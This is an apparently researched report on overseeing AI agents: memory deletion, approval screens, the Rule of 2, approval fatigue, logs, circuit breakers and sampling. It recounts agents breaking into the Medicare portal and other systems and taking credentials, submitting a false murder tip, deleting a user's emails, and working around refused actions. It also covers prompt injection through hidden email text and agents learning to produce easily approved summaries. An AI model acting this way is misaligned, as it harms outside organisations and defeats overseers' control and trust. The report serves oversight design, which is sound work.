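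Ohrimenko proposes that deleting a message should also delete every reply the model wrote with that message in view, every reply it wrote with those replies in view, and so on. This catches paraphrases that a keyword search would miss. But it also deletes a lot of unrelated text, because if the model always sees the whole conversation, deleting one message deletes every later reply. Ohrimenko's system therefore shows the model only the most relevant earlier messages and records which ones it used.

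*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret and then deleted it with otherwise matched agents that had never seen it, to rule out lucky guesses. A single question recovered the secret from about two thirds of the agents that had deleted it and from none of the others. The main test used a small open model and made-up secrets.

Deleting every copy of a secret would still leave other records that hint at it. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations, along with ordinary records, such as a booking or a dinner, that someone could use to infer the secrets. To forget a secret, a system must delete every statement of it and enough other records that the rest no longer imply it. After the researchers deleted the statements and everything derived from them, a model given the remaining relevant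 records still recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets. After ten more deletions, chosen by a model, it recovered 39% to 76%.

The researchers planted enough clues to reveal each secret, so the first range does not measure how often real secrets leave enough clues to be recovered. In one memory system, deleting the statements reduced the assistant's correct answers from over 90% to between 57% and 60%, but at least 96% of the secrets could still be recovered from the stored records. Asking an assistant whether it still remembers something is therefore a poor test of deletion.

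### Changing routes and broad access

A small delay can change the steps an agent takes, and so change who receives personal data. For example, an agent might book an employee's hotel in Lisbon through the usual website on Monday. On Tuesday that site responds slowly, so the agent tries two others and gives both the employee's name and travel dates. The organisation must tell people who their data goes to, but it may not know until after the data has been sent. It also cannot easily show in advance that every transfer will serve the original purpose.

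The AEPD suggests having a list of approved services and having people set the main steps of the agent's plan in advance, while the agent fills in the details. It also recommends recording the inputs and settings of each run so that someone can repeat the run and investigate errors.

The broader an agent's credentials, the further an error can spread. An agent that misreads a calendar can turn that mistake into many wrong actions if it can also send email, edit the customer database and buy things. CIANum cites an employee of a large technology company whose agent deleted many of her work emails while she struggled to stop it remotely. The AEPD adds that an agent might accept a website's terms or give consent in the user's name, creating a relationship with a company the user has never heard of.

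An attacker can exploit the same access. An email may contain instructions in white text on a white background, which a person cannot see but an agent may follow when it summarises the message. If the agent can read confidential files and contact outside servers, the attacker may obtain the files without the user clicking on anything. The AEPD recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, for a limited time. It uses a security guideline called the Rule of 2 to identify combinations of powers that need human supervision.

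### Whether an agent could use less data than an assistant

The AEPD argues that agents do not inevitably process more data. An office assistant who books the Lisbon trip reads the same calendar and uses the same websites, so replacing the assistant with an agent that has the same access need not increase the data processed. It could even reduce the data involved. An agent can contact services without letting them track the employee with cookies, and it can use one-time tokens in place of her identity where a service requires a login. It can also process sensitive records without any colleague reading them.

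Software can also separate the steps of a task so that each uses only the data it needs, whereas a human assistant who does every step inevitably sees all the data. In the AEPD's example of automatic email replies, the grammar check does not need the recipient's name, and the sending step does not need to analyse the message's contents.

Li and Xu's program intercepts each tool call an AI agent makes and rewrites it before sending it on. It scores each unnecessary detail by multiplying its sensitivity by a factor for how far the organisation can trust the recipient. A weather request that contains a cancer hospital's name, street address and postcode scores 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Replacing all three with "New York, NY" reduces the score to zero without changing the forecast. Across 307 calls by three models, rewriting reduced the score by 81% to 92%, and the calls still contained what the tools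 needed. However, in the researchers' own benchmark, the program's standard detector found only 43% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that companies tend to define their purposes for using data so broadly, for example as "improving services", that almost any data seems necessary. An agent could instead tie each use of data to the task the user has just authorised. But someone must then work out what data a vague request requires, and the agent may need permissions before anyone knows the answer.

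Developers also have a reason to give agents access to more data. Some people the ICO consulted said that agents learn and perform better with wide access to context, while others wanted users to choose at the outset what an agent may see. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent information just because it might be useful later.

The AEPD bases its case on how agents can be designed and does not measure them against human assistants. Common practice can be far from that design. The agents that Goel and Gurevych tested received the whole workspace and had to choose what to leave out. For the Lisbon trip, the organisation could instead build a calendar tool that gives the model only the destination, the dates and the latest time she can return, so that the model never receives the hospital appointment.

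## Human approval before a system acts

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal roles. A process with a human in the loop can't produce a decision without that person, while a system with a human on the loop decides by itself unless the person steps in.

Someone who must approve an action and someone who can only object to it may see almost the same screen, but their roles differ in what happens when they don't respond. Suppose an agent drafts a formal notice to the tenant of flat 14 and the property manager is away. The tenant gets no notice if the agent needs the manager's signature, but she does get one if the agent sends it at five o'clock unless he objects.

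One person can have different roles for different decisions. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. A person can control the emergency braking only by setting limits beforehand, such as how sensitive the system is, and revising them later.

Somebody who clicks "approve" every time is a gate too, but Baum and Laux do not count that as meaningful oversight.

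### What triggers a request and what the approver sees

Some requests for approval come at fixed points, which Safin and Balta (2026) call checkpoints in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. The process always pauses there, however good the agent's work is. Others come through what they call escalation, where the agent itself decides to stop, for instance because its inputs contradict each other. Escalation produces fewer requests but depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong, and the agent that mistook a sick tenant for an absent one had no reason to stop.

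Many coding agents work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and need approval only to reach outside it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

Approval requests often give users too little information to judge the proposed action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had seen a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a harmless-looking command that starts a script also approves everything in the script.

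An approval request can describe the next step accurately and still mislead the person approving it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request does not show what the report contains.

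Researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. With a short description of the action, people approved 55% of these unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and showing the original instructions plus a full log reduced it to 32.5%. The last version gave the same facts as the log but also stated their combined consequence, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and people still approved 24.2%. More information fairly clearly helped, but with 20 people per screen, the last improvement could be due to chance.

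The approver's options matter too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* lists products that offer only "allow" and "deny", others that let the approver edit the action before it runs, and some that accept comments. For example, a property manager who spots a wrong amount in a notice needs to be able to correct it.

A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent carried on another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. An agent may be designed to try another way after a refusal. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, software checks risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent looks for a safer route after this check refuses an action, and it turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty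 in total. If no user is available, the program ends. An approver in the apartment block would need to be able to refuse the aim ("no notice to flat 14 this month") as well as the individual letter.

### Four reasons to require approval

The AEPD recommends that organisations define at the design stage which actions need a person's approval. It gives four grounds:

- The action has a high impact, such as a change to sensitive data, a final decision in healthcare or a step that could create legal liability.
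- Nobody can undo it, as with a permanent deletion, a payment or a message sent to someone.
- It is unusual, for example because the agent opens a database outside its normal work or picks a delivery route twice the median length.
- The user has asked to approve it, perhaps for purchases above a certain amount.

The second ground is broad, since it covers every email. Applied literally, it would require an organisation to approve event newsletters as well as eviction letters, so in practice the organisation also has to consider impact. Safin and Balta add that whether an action is reversible depends on the action and how hard it is to undo, not on who authorised it. A mistaken payment is just as hard to recover after a manager has approved it. It is often safer to change the action so that the agent saves a draft or a pending entry that staff can still amend.

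The other grounds also have gaps. Software can flag only what somebody has defined as unusual, and turning down the heating in an apparently empty flat would look routine. The user who sets the limits may be the landlord, whose tolerance for risk differs from the tenant's.

### The Rule of 2

The Rule of 2 began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is one version for AI agents. Under this version, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties: it processes input that nobody controls, it can access sensitive information, and it acts without human supervision.

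The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email automatically. If the agent reads mail from anyone, can open confidential files and sends replies by itself, it has all three properties, and hidden instructions in a message could make it send those files out. The rule forbids combining all three properties but allows any two.

An agent that reads mail from anyone and can access sensitive files must not act alone. Either a person must approve each reply or, in Meta's version of this rule, the agent may write only to trusted recipients. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) also counts changes to the agent's long-term memory as actions, so checking outgoing mail is not enough.

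An agent with access to sensitive files may send replies without human approval if the information it processes is secure and reliable. Meta suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. This helps, but it does not block mail from a friend's account that somebody else has taken over.

The remaining pair lets the agent read mail from anyone and reply by itself, provided it has no access to sensitive or personal data. This is hard with email, which usually contains a name and often much more personal data. An agent that could only send a fixed acknowledgement would come close to meeting this condition.

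Even the permitted pairs can cause harm. An agent that controls the front door and sees only the camera image has no access to confidential files, but a visitor could still get in by holding up a sign saying the manager has approved entry. The heating agent in flat 14 used the building's own meters, so no attacker was involved. It satisfied the rule and still left a sick tenant in the cold.

The AEPD calls the rule a minimum focused on cybersecurity. The rule does not cover whether data is complete, current and unbiased, whether the agent uses more data than necessary, or whether the law restricts the automated decision. Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

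### Permissions that a person sets in advance

A person can also decide once and have software apply the decision to every tool call. The AEPD's list of approved services works this way, as does the maximum set of tools and data it recommends for each purpose. For instance, an agent that answers questions about regulations needs no web access if the organisation already has an up-to-date collection of them. Baum and Laux count such limits as human involvement if people watch how the system behaves and revise the limits.

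Fatigue doesn't weaken limits of this kind, but people may set them badly or avoid setting them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. Users of the commercial agents often had to choose between frequent requests and an automatic reviewer that they could barely inspect or control. The researchers found no way to set permissions in the mode where ChatGPT operates a remote browser.

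Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether rules set in advance protect people better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group decided whether to approve each action. For the second group, a model let through actions that looked harmless and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

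The group that reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, while the group that set its own rules blocked only about 40%. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Where they had chosen "allow" or "never", the rules stopped 31 of 46 excessive actions. People who choose "never" are probably more cautious to begin with, so the comparison is rough. Still, an "ask" rule postpones the decision without improving it.

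### Two thousand requests a day

Suppose an organisation's agents produce 2,000 approval requests a day. At 90 seconds each, reviewing them takes 50 hours, which would occupy more than six people for a full eight-hour day. At 10 seconds each, it takes under 6 hours, and one person can do it. An organisation that assigns only one person therefore limits how carefully that person can read each request, whatever its policy requires. The AEPD expects reviewers to have the time they need for each decision.

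Yan and Hossain and colleagues measured times that illustrate this in practice. Their studies used different tasks, so the error rates can be compared only within each study.

| Seconds per request | Hours for 2,000 requests | Basis | Unsafe or excessive requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.4 | Yan, every action approved separately | 40% |
| 10 | 5.6 | Assumption | – |
| 16 | 9.1 | Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55% |
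| 33 | 18.4 | Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 24% |
| 90 | 50 | Assumption | – |

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the better screen took twice as long to use but more than halved unsafe approvals. No reviewer could use it for 2,000 requests in one shift. At 90 seconds per request, a reviewer who spends five hours a day on approvals can handle 200, so the organisation would have to remove nine out of ten requests or hire more reviewers.

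### How often users approve without reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review requests, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless.

In a more informative experiment from the same publication, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. So fatigue lowered the rate, but most testers missed the command even when they were fresh. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

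Anthropic published these results to justify making that check the default in place of the requests, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had no project of their own to lose, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. They did much worse than the people in the other two experiments, perhaps because those people saw a bad request every two or three decisions. Real users rarely see one, so the lower figure may be closer to how people perform in ordinary work.

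Some users turn approval requests off instead of reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found automatic approval in 80 of its 290 reports, and attributes it to the hundreds of requests that a session can otherwise involve. Experienced users of Claude Code also approve fewer steps individually but interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

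### The argument that oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now build and deploy agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them, so tired users are only part of the problem.

Flexible agents need human oversight while they run, because developers can't test every sequence of steps an agent might take, and checking only the final output misses errors. But the person watching is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. That person must follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that appear faster than anyone can read them, on screens designed around the agent's work rather than what a reviewer needs to know.

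The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and her co-authors cite studies in which people who relied on AI lost skills, thought less critically or missed abnormalities. A programmer who stops writing code gets worse at judging it, and one who learned the job with an agent may never have been able to judge it well.

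They also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. This would further weaken the next round of oversight.

Mitchell and her co-authors suggest that developers could limit what an agent may do without approval, group related actions for joint review, and add deliberate friction, such as asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's proposal. They say employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop targets that reward fast approval. The person who approves an action should not benefit from it. They also suggest measuring review times, but warn that employers could use the data to monitor staff.

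They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations help, but say that users rarely study them closely and that a wrong one can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated this and that laws require oversight now.

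The argument about attention is well supported, and the experiment with the testers fits it. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, since much of it comes from other kinds of automation, early studies and users' own accounts. The feedback loop is a plausible mechanism, but Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

### Fewer requests, approved plans and limits by risk

One option is for a system to ask for approval less often and at better moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that compares the time a check takes with the time needed to find and redo a mistake. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred the model's intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. But the model minimises working time and assumes that the user can redo a faulty step. Redoing the step doesn't help if, for example, a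 tenant has already received a mistaken notice.

Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily improve their decisions. In Yan's experiment, a model screened 18 actions and sent only 10 of them to people for approval, including all seven excessive ones. People blocked just 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the group that saw all 18. A day of 18 actions may be too short for the benefit to appear.

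People seem to engage more with plans than with single requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of the requests. Many of those plan rejections probably concern how to do the work rather than whether it is safe, but the users had at least read the plan. Approving a plan protects people only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which experienced developers assumed that it would. Hossain and colleagues suggest tying each approval to the exact action and checking again if its details change.

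Basing approval requirements on risk reserves human attention for the actions that need it. Safin and Balta argue that an agent with little supervision should have limited powers, such as reading legislation and writing briefings, while an agent that can submit final documents needs a person involved at each important step. In the apartment block, the manager could let reminders go out without reading them and spend his 90 seconds on formal notices.

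Software can do much of the work of deciding which actions need human approval. Anthropic's automated check does this, although an earlier version let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Door locks, heating and cameras

Requests to open a front door have to reach somebody within seconds. It makes sense to ask the tenant whether to admit an unexpected visitor, because she knows whether she is waiting for a nurse. If she doesn't answer, the door stays locked. That is a nuisance for a courier and could be dangerous for her if she is too ill to reach her phone, so the visitor also needs a way to call someone else. Opening the door from the inside during a fire should not require approval. Issuing a new permanent key or removing a tenant's access can wait for a manager's signature.

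Heating allows more time because a flat cools slowly, but it involves far too many small decisions for a person to approve each one. Sixty flats with one valve adjustment every quarter of an hour would produce 5,760 requests a day. Setting a lower limit of 17 degrees in advance removes the need for individual approval of most adjustments. Before going below that limit, the system can message the tenant, the only person certain to know whether she is at home, and leave the heating on until she replies.

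A camera records a passer-by before anyone can approve that recording. Approval is useful earlier, when someone decides where to install the camera, whether to switch on face recognition and whom to put on the watchlist. It is also useful afterwards, before the system gives footage to an outsider or someone acts on a match. The passer-by takes no part in any of these decisions.

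## Supervising, stopping and checking systems that act by themselves

Nobody can approve 5,760 radiator adjustments a day, so the owner of the apartment block has to let the agent make most of them on its own. A person can still affect the outcome, but only if the system records what it did, a person or program picks out the entries that look wrong, and someone with authority then hears about them in time to stop the system and repair the damage.

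### Logs that nobody reads

An activity log records what a system did and when. For the radiator in flat 14, a useful entry would contain the meter readings, the inference that the flat was empty, the rule or model version that led to the command, the command itself and the valve's response. The AEPD lists this kind of traceability among its measures for controlling agents.

Even a complete log can fail to reveal an incident if nobody checks the right part of it. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (step-by-step records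 of a model's work) and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Reading those would have taken people 230,000 hours at 90 seconds each, so Claude reviewed them instead. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly reassuring, but the result depends on Claude's ability to recognise a serious incident.

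### Alerts and the people who receive them

An anomaly alert notifies staff of unusual events. It can use a fixed limit, such as a flat's temperature falling below 17 degrees, or a comparison with past behaviour, such as an agent opening ten times as many tenant files as it did last week. Fixed limits catch only problems that somebody anticipated, while comparisons can catch unexpected ones but also flag harmless changes. False alerts can easily outnumber real ones, as they do when police look for a few faces in a crowd, and staff who get a hundred false alerts a day will stop reading them.

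Neither method helps much when the error looks routine, as it did in flat 14. A better alert would use evidence the agent did not rely on. If the tenant turns her thermostat back up, she is almost certainly at home. The system should then report the contradiction to the caretaker instead of lowering the temperature again at the next update.

An alert also needs a recipient. The AEPD lists escalation paths among its measures. A workable path specifies who gets the alert, a deputy, how long they have to respond, and what the system does if nobody answers. This default matters most at night. If flat 14 is getting colder at three in the morning and the caretaker is asleep, restoring the heat costs the owner very little, so the system should do that without waiting. The recipient must also be able to act on the alert, because a caretaker who has to call the software firm to change a setting can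 only pass on the message.

### Circuit breakers and stop buttons

A circuit breaker automatically halts a system that crosses a limit. Some limits are counts. For example, a breaker might end a task after 50 steps or block more than 20 letters an hour. The AEPD recommends "hard step limits" along with circuit breakers. A step limit is useful when an agent keeps trying new routes to a goal it can't reach.

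Other breakers evaluate what an agent is doing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, meant to detect when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This order suits fast systems because the person investigates after the agent has been stopped and doesn't have to react faster than the agent acts.

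The breaker should be separate from the agent. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, says that a system that needs containing should not be responsible for containing itself (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Even a separate breaker reacts only to what its designers chose to measure. A limit of 20 letters an hour would stop a runaway mailing but not a single wrongful notice to flat 14.

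A stop button is slower than an automatic stop because a person has to decide when to press it. If an agent sends a letter every two seconds and its supervisor takes a minute to notice a problem and press the button, 30 letters will already have gone to tenants or suppliers. If the software holds each letter in an outbox for ten minutes, the supervisor can stop all 30.

The button also has to stop everything the agent has started. An agent may have handed work to other agents or scheduled a task for the next morning, and these can continue after someone closes the main window. Withdrawing the agent's credentials stops it more thoroughly, because every later tool call that needs a login then fails. The button must also work remotely, which is how the employee whose agent deleted her emails was trying to stop it.

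Stopping an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. If an agent cancels a tenant's electronic key before issuing a new one, stopping it between the two steps locks the tenant out. Developers can avoid this by having the agent issue the new key first, or by grouping the steps so that the system completes both or neither.

### What staff can undo

Reversing an action restores the earlier state of a device or record. It does not always restore the situation of the person affected.

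| Action | What staff can restore | What they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a radiator to 15 degrees | The old setting, within seconds | The hours a sick tenant spent in the cold |
| Keep the front door locked | Access for the next visitor | The visit, if the nurse has left |
| Record flat 14 as empty | The record, by correcting it | Decisions already based on it |
| Delete a file | The last backup, if there is one | Changes made since that backup |
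| Send a formal notice | The tenant's position, if the law allows withdrawal | Anything she did because of the notice |
| Send personal data to a third party | Nothing directly | Control over the recipient's copies |

Sending data to a third party differs from everything else in the table because the organisation no longer controls the data. The organisation can ask the recipient to delete it, but can't check every backup, and someone may already have read the data. Supervision during operation is therefore reasonable for most heating settings, but disclosures must be checked before they happen.

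Undoing an action also depends on finding the error in time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can't use them to repair a mistake it discovers after 80 days. The AEPD lists the reversibility of agents' actions as a separate measure, and an organisation could apply it by keeping actions reversible for longer than it usually takes to notice an error.

### Manual override and safe states

Physical devices need a control that people can use on the spot. The tenant in flat 14 should be able to turn the radiator valve by hand even if the platform is down, and her setting should take priority over the agent's next command. Otherwise the agent will undo her change a quarter of an hour later. But if her override never expires, a forgotten setting could heat an empty flat all winter. An override that lasts for a fixed period, perhaps until the next morning with the option to extend it, avoids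 both problems.

Designers also have to choose the state a device falls back to when someone stops the system, the power fails or the connection drops. Turning the device off is often the wrong choice, and so is keeping the last command, because that command may be why someone stopped the system.

- Heating should return to an ordinary thermostat at a normal temperature. In a cold winter, switching it off could endanger tenants and burst the pipes.
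- A front door should always open from the inside. From the outside it can stay locked, provided that residents have a mechanical key and the emergency services can get in.
- Traffic signals can return to a fixed timetable that was in place before the software began adjusting them, or to flashing lights that tell drivers to give way.
- A self-driving car can't just stop in its lane on a motorway. It has to slow down and reach a safe place first.
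- A camera that identifies visitors can stop identifying them and leave the caretaker with a live picture.

The camera example shows that what counts as a safe state depends on whom the designer means to protect. Switching the camera off completely is best for bystanders' privacy, but a resident who relies on it to detect falls would lose that protection without knowing. Staff need to test safe states regularly, since a fallback that nobody has used for three years may fail when needed.

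### Checking a sample

When decisions are too numerous or too fast to watch, an organisation can have people check a random sample afterwards. The world's privacy regulators accept this as an alternative to reviewing every decision. How well this works depends on the error rate and the number of checks.

If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n random checks find only correct decisions is (1-p)^n, so the chance that they find at least one error is 1-(1-p)^n. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding at least one error is about 63% with 100 checks and about 95% with 300.

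| Error rate | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 26% |

A system can still make many errors when a sample of its actions shows none. If 300 checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, but in a building with 5,760 adjustments a day, a rate just under 1% means more than 50 wrong adjustments daily. The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the error rate is 1%, a checker who misses half the errors has a 78% chance of finding one in 300 checks, instead of 95%. A checker who sees only "flat empty, radiator at 15 degrees" will probably miss the mistake in flat 14 every time.

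A random sample can easily miss rare, severe errors. Anthropic's search found four break-ins among 481 million transcripts. If each had taken up one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Organisations can partly compensate by checking more where the possible harm is greater. The property manager could read every formal notice and only one in fifty friendly reminders.

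Sampling can also detect errors without revealing that they all affect the same group of people. Suppose 2% of an agent's heating decisions concern tenants who are ill in bed, and the agent gets half of those wrong and all others right. A sample of 300 decisions will include about six that concern ill tenants, and about three errors. The owner will read that the system is 99% accurate, even though it gets half the decisions about ill tenants wrong.

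Sampling ill tenants separately would reveal this quickly, since 100 checks would find about 50 errors. But the owner would first have to suspect that the system makes errors with ill tenants, and would need a list of them, which is sensitive health data. Separately sampling flats whose tenants overrode the system or complained would be less intrusive.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. OpenAI apologised for the break-in and for its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the statement at length.

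The agent's task was to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI wanted its models to answer such questions from published statistics. The agent had trouble finding the figure. It found a way into the non-public part of the service and searched technical information and source code there. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records. The model was for internal use and ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products.

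Documents released in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI was slow to discover the break-in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it took place early on 19 June, Australian time, and that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began the review because its agents had breached another organisation, the AI platform Hugging Face, in July.

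OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email about 35 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI says it had waited since mid-August because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even after the wait, its account was inaccurate. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but OpenAI's later statement includes credentials among the things the agent retrieved. An agency that knows its credentials are exposed can replace them the same day.

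OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and called staff for urgent review. That may well be true, but companies can most easily detect the kinds of incidents they have already studied.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false murder tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages, including one on that site, and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report. The model wrote on the form, "I may have information regarding this case,"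 according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

In this case, false information about a real killing entered police records, but no personal data leaked. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, so it does not seem to have misled any detective. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the submission. Fortune does not report when Anthropic noticed, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from slow detection rather than slow notification.

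Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour and says the instances identified had minimal real-world impact. The police took the matter more seriously, citing the victims' families and the investigators who work on such cases.

In both incidents, the affected organisation learned of the agent's action only because the AI company reported it. The log explaining what had happened was on that company's servers. A stop button would not have helped, because nobody knew the agent was doing anything that needed to be stopped.

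### Setting the terms in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people should exercise much of their control before an agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, with dozens of items an hour. She loses the benefit of having an agent if she reviews every action, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she may not notice harm until it has built up from many small steps. They conclude that reacting to what an agent does, either during the work or later, can't be enough.

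Under this proposal, the person in charge writes a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must turn to a human. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round. For the apartment block, an agenda might contain a rule (never go below 17 degrees without the tenant's reply), a value (if in doubt, assume that somebody is at home) and a condition for escalation (any letter that affects a lease).

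The idea draws on older accounts of delegation. A manager who delegates a complex task sets goals and limits at the start and assesses the result at the end. The manager can also rely on an employee's training and knowledge of the workplace, and ask whether the employee understands why a limit matters. Baum and colleagues argue that a person in charge of an AI agent can't reliably do either, and so has to write down the underlying reasons. They distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, from distal reasons, which are the broader plans and values behind it. For example, a self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly but still fail to meet its passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly.

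This distinction fits the Medicare case well. The agent pursued the immediate aim, a spending figure, and disregarded the purpose of the exercise, which was to learn to work with public information. The most useful line in an agenda would have covered what to do if the agent could not find the figure by permitted means. According to Fortune, Anthropic describes a similar weakness in its own models and says that most of the behaviours in its October report are forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

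A written rule might not have been enough. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures in specifying the agenda, in translating it for the system, in the agent's compliance and in later inspection. If OpenAI instructed the agent to use only published statistics, the agent failed to comply. If OpenAI intended that limit but never stated it, the specification was at fault. Blocking live internet access works in either case because it doesn't depend on the agent's compliance. People also decide on the block in advance, so it supports the argument for anticipatory oversight, but mainly for limits that software enforces.

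In the Philadelphia case, nobody planning a test on random web pages would have thought of a murder tip line, but they could have expected some pages to contain forms. A rule against submitting anything on a real website would have prevented the false tip. Rules about kinds of action, such as sending, paying, deleting and submitting, probably work better in unfamiliar situations than rules about topics.

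There is little evidence yet on how well people write such agendas. Rules set in advance did poorly in Yan's experiment, but participants could not inspect the results and improve the rules. Baum and colleagues rely on that part of the cycle to correct early mistakes.

Inspection also came late in the Medicare case. OpenAI had the records of the break-in from the day it happened but began looking through them only after a different incident. An agenda would need a date for the inspection as well as rules for the agent. It should also specify which outsiders the organisation must inform if something goes wrong, and how quickly. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets the agenda must answer for the agent's actions even without being at fault, because they could have taken precautions. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police could not ask anyone to answer for what had happened until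 the companies told them about it.

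## How well human overseers catch errors, and what they need

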